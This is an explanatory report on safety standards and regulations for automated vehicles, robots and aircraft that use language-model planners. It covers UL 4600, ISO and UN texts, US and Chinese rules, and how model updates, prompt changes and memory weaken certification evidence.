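UL 4600 is a standard from the American organisation UL for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. Philip Koopman, who has questioned how well machine learning fits the Vee process, led the original drafting.

A developer following UL 4600 must write a safety case for the whole product and have it independently assessed. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no type of planner, so a VLA is as admissible as a conventional one. It includes long lists of topics that the safety case must address or justify omitting, which make it harder for a developer to overlook something like emergency scenes. The lists do not specify how much evidence is enough for a language model.

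UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used after release to check whether a claim still holds. The European Commission presented research on such indicators to a UN working group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents from UN meetings on vehicle rules. The researchers used American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. At distinguishing crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

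Neither indicator would detect a van driving over a hose on an otherwise empty street. To track such misjudgments, the van's developer would need a different indicator, such as how often a van drives over an object that its software had not positively identified.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. It addresses the whole automated vehicle, so a developer can base a safety case on the planner, monitor, ODD and remote assistants together. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so it probably has the same gap for pretraining data.

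### Documents in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 22440 will build on TR 5469 in three parts. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements that an assessor checks. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* states that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 1 holds the requirements, for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the project page *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

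The drafts of the next IEC 61508 refer only Class II technology to this specification, so a Class III planner apparently has no way to conform to either document.

The current editions of the car standards are still ISO 26262:2018 and ISO 21448:2022. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262 and has marked ISO 21448 for revision. ISO must also extend, convert or withdraw ISO/PAS 8800 by December 2027, because under ISO's rules a publicly available specification lasts three years and can be extended once, for three more.

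In September 2026, China announced another project, an international standard for AI safety in vehicles. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CRI, describes Chinese and American experts as joint leaders, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. The project is meant to address large AI models explicitly, including their uncertainty and the difficulty of interpreting them. China's standards administration has approved only the start of the work, so developers do not yet have a text to follow.

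Li Bo, the lead researcher quoted in the report, gives a target of at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours. This would be a lenient limit for dangerous failures. A thousand vans each operating 3,000 hours a year could have 300 failures a year and still meet it. The usual ASIL D hardware target is 10,000 times stricter, although it covers a different kind of failure.

The invented van meets a hose about once every 10,000 hours, so it could drive over every hose and still meet the target if it made no other mistakes. Li says developers must divide the overall rate among AI subsystems and scenarios. This division will matter more than the overall rate because it determines whether hoses get their own limit. Dividing the rate also requires a list of scenarios, which brings back the problem with sub-claim 4.

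### United Nations rules

Whether a company may put a van on the road depends on vehicle law, not on these documents. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with similar technical content but different legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The UN Regulation is binding on the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, open to a group that includes the United States and China, is a template that each country may turn into domestic law.

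The binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its member parties of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Both texts require a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a drafting record in which a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have their safety management systems audited and show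 that their simulators are credible.

This approach suits a language-model planner better than ISO 26262 does, because nobody has to trace a requirement to a line of code. It also leaves the hardest judgement to the approval authority, which has to decide whether the developer's evidence shows that the van drives as well as a competent driver. According to a British paper from autumn 2026, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provisions on how to assess them.

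Neither text specifically addresses language-model planners. A Japanese proposal from October on end-to-end AI systems comes closest. Japan is concerned about limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. It proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need separate requirements, and only then amend the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for the next phase will hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with safety cases on the agenda.

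Another British paper considers letting an authority approve a supplier's automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as already happens with lights and tyres. One approval could then serve several vehicle makers. But the paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems would be worse for a planner built on a third company's base model.

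The European Union has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and authorities to assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios. In countries that apply UN rules, cars with supervised assistance, such as those Li Auto and XPENG sell, instead come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024.

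### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and in May 2026 the United States still had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on the UN template. Parties to the agreement are expected to begin incorporating such a template into national law, but a country that decides it cannot only has to explain why in writing.

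NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until the end of July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases and interactions with emergency responders, so the guidance may eventually cover cases like the fire hose. Until then, a developer could legally deploy a language-model planner without showing NHTSA a safety case, although state rules may add conditions. NHTSA could still investigate after deployment and seek a recall, as it has with Waymo.

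China's industry ministry announced a binding national standard for autonomous driving systems on 4 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Beijing Review's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, but not to automated parking. Manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests and manage safety throughout the product's life. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) had reported in June that the national rules would build on the UN template with more detailed technical requirements. The ministry's published summary does not mention language models. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the ministry also plans stricter control over which vehicles may enter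 the market.

### Factory robots and aircraft

Robots sold in the European Union come under the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, a binding law that applies from 20 January 2027. It does not name language models, but it requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions.

A VLA that chooses a factory robot's next task would probably not be subject to this requirement if conventional force limits and protective stops ensured safety. If the VLA itself controlled when the robot stopped for a person, the requirement would apply if a model frozen before sale still counts as self-evolving, which the wording leaves open to dispute. In either case, the manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole machine.

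The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about how much authority AI may have. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance without legal force, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers following it should also show that their data are complete and representative of the operating conditions, which is hardly possible for data collected from the internet. An aviation counterpart of the van's planner would be too autonomous for the guidance to cover. Even if it were covered, its developer would struggle to meet the data requirement.

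### When an update voids the evidence

A safety case applies to one version of a system. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. The report's example classification therefore allows only offline learning during development at usage levels A1 to C. But a language-model planner's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen.

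| Change | What the developer must test again | What usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, from retraining or a new base model | All of the planner's behaviour | Evidence on hardware, the operating system and an independent monitor |
| Compressed weights | All of the planner's behaviour | The same, plus records of the training data |
| New standing instructions (the prompt) | In practice, all of the planner's behaviour | The same, plus records of the training data |
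| New decoding settings, such as more randomness or a longer text limit | Failure rates and worst-case response time | Records of the training data |
| New chip or arithmetic software | Response time and a comparison of sample drives | Average results, if the comparison supports them |

The prompt is the easiest of these to underestimate, because an engineer can change a sentence of it in a minute. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, a new date in a model's instructions could change the output on more than a third of problems. Compression is similarly risky. Runwal and colleagues' detector missed most anomalies in one compressed format.

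A planner with a memory is even harder to certify. If each van stores notes about past deliveries and reads them on later trips, each van soon becomes a variant that nobody tested. The weights have not changed, so it is debatable whether this counts as learning. The developer could treat the notes as part of the software version, or limit them to harmless facts such as where customers want their parcels left.

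Repeating known tests takes fairly little computing time. At 30 seconds each, 30,000 simulated hose scenes take 250 hours on one machine, or two and a half hours on 100 machines. Driving evidence is much harder to replace. A fleet of 1,000 vans needs a year without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million hours. If the developer releases a new version every month, each version is driven for only 250,000 hours, enough to support a rate of about one in 83,000 hours. Frequent updates therefore weaken sub-claim 4, which depends most on driving evidence and is already the weakest part of the safety case.

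Developers can reasonably argue that a slightly changed model will behave much like the old one, and that earlier driving is still some evidence of its safety. But it is hard to show that the model's behavior has changed only slightly in every kind of scene. For example, an average over all driving might not have revealed the school-bus defect in Waymo's August 2025 release.

UN Regulation No. 156, which sets general rules for vehicle software, requires a manufacturer to check whether an update affects an approved system and, if so, to return to the authority. At a UN meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA agreed that this requirement also applies to a new version of AI software relevant to approval. The following May, CLEPA and OICA maintained in their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that existing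 vehicle rules still worked for AI as carmakers then used it. When OICA presented the paper, an expert from another UN agency praised testing software and freezing it before deployment.

The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026. Authorities would check how a manufacturer manages its data, training, testing and model changes, instead of re-approving model updates. Manufacturers could then correct dangerous behaviour quickly, without leaving the defect on the road while they wait for approval. However, a well-run process can still produce a bad version, and the authority would learn of it only from incidents.

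As a compromise, the authority could approve a plan for updates in advance. The developer could then release a new version without a fresh approval if it passed a secret set of the authority's test scenes, including protected and unprotected hoses. The authority would have to limit the number of attempts or change the scenes. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, a developer who submits 20 unsafe versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes.
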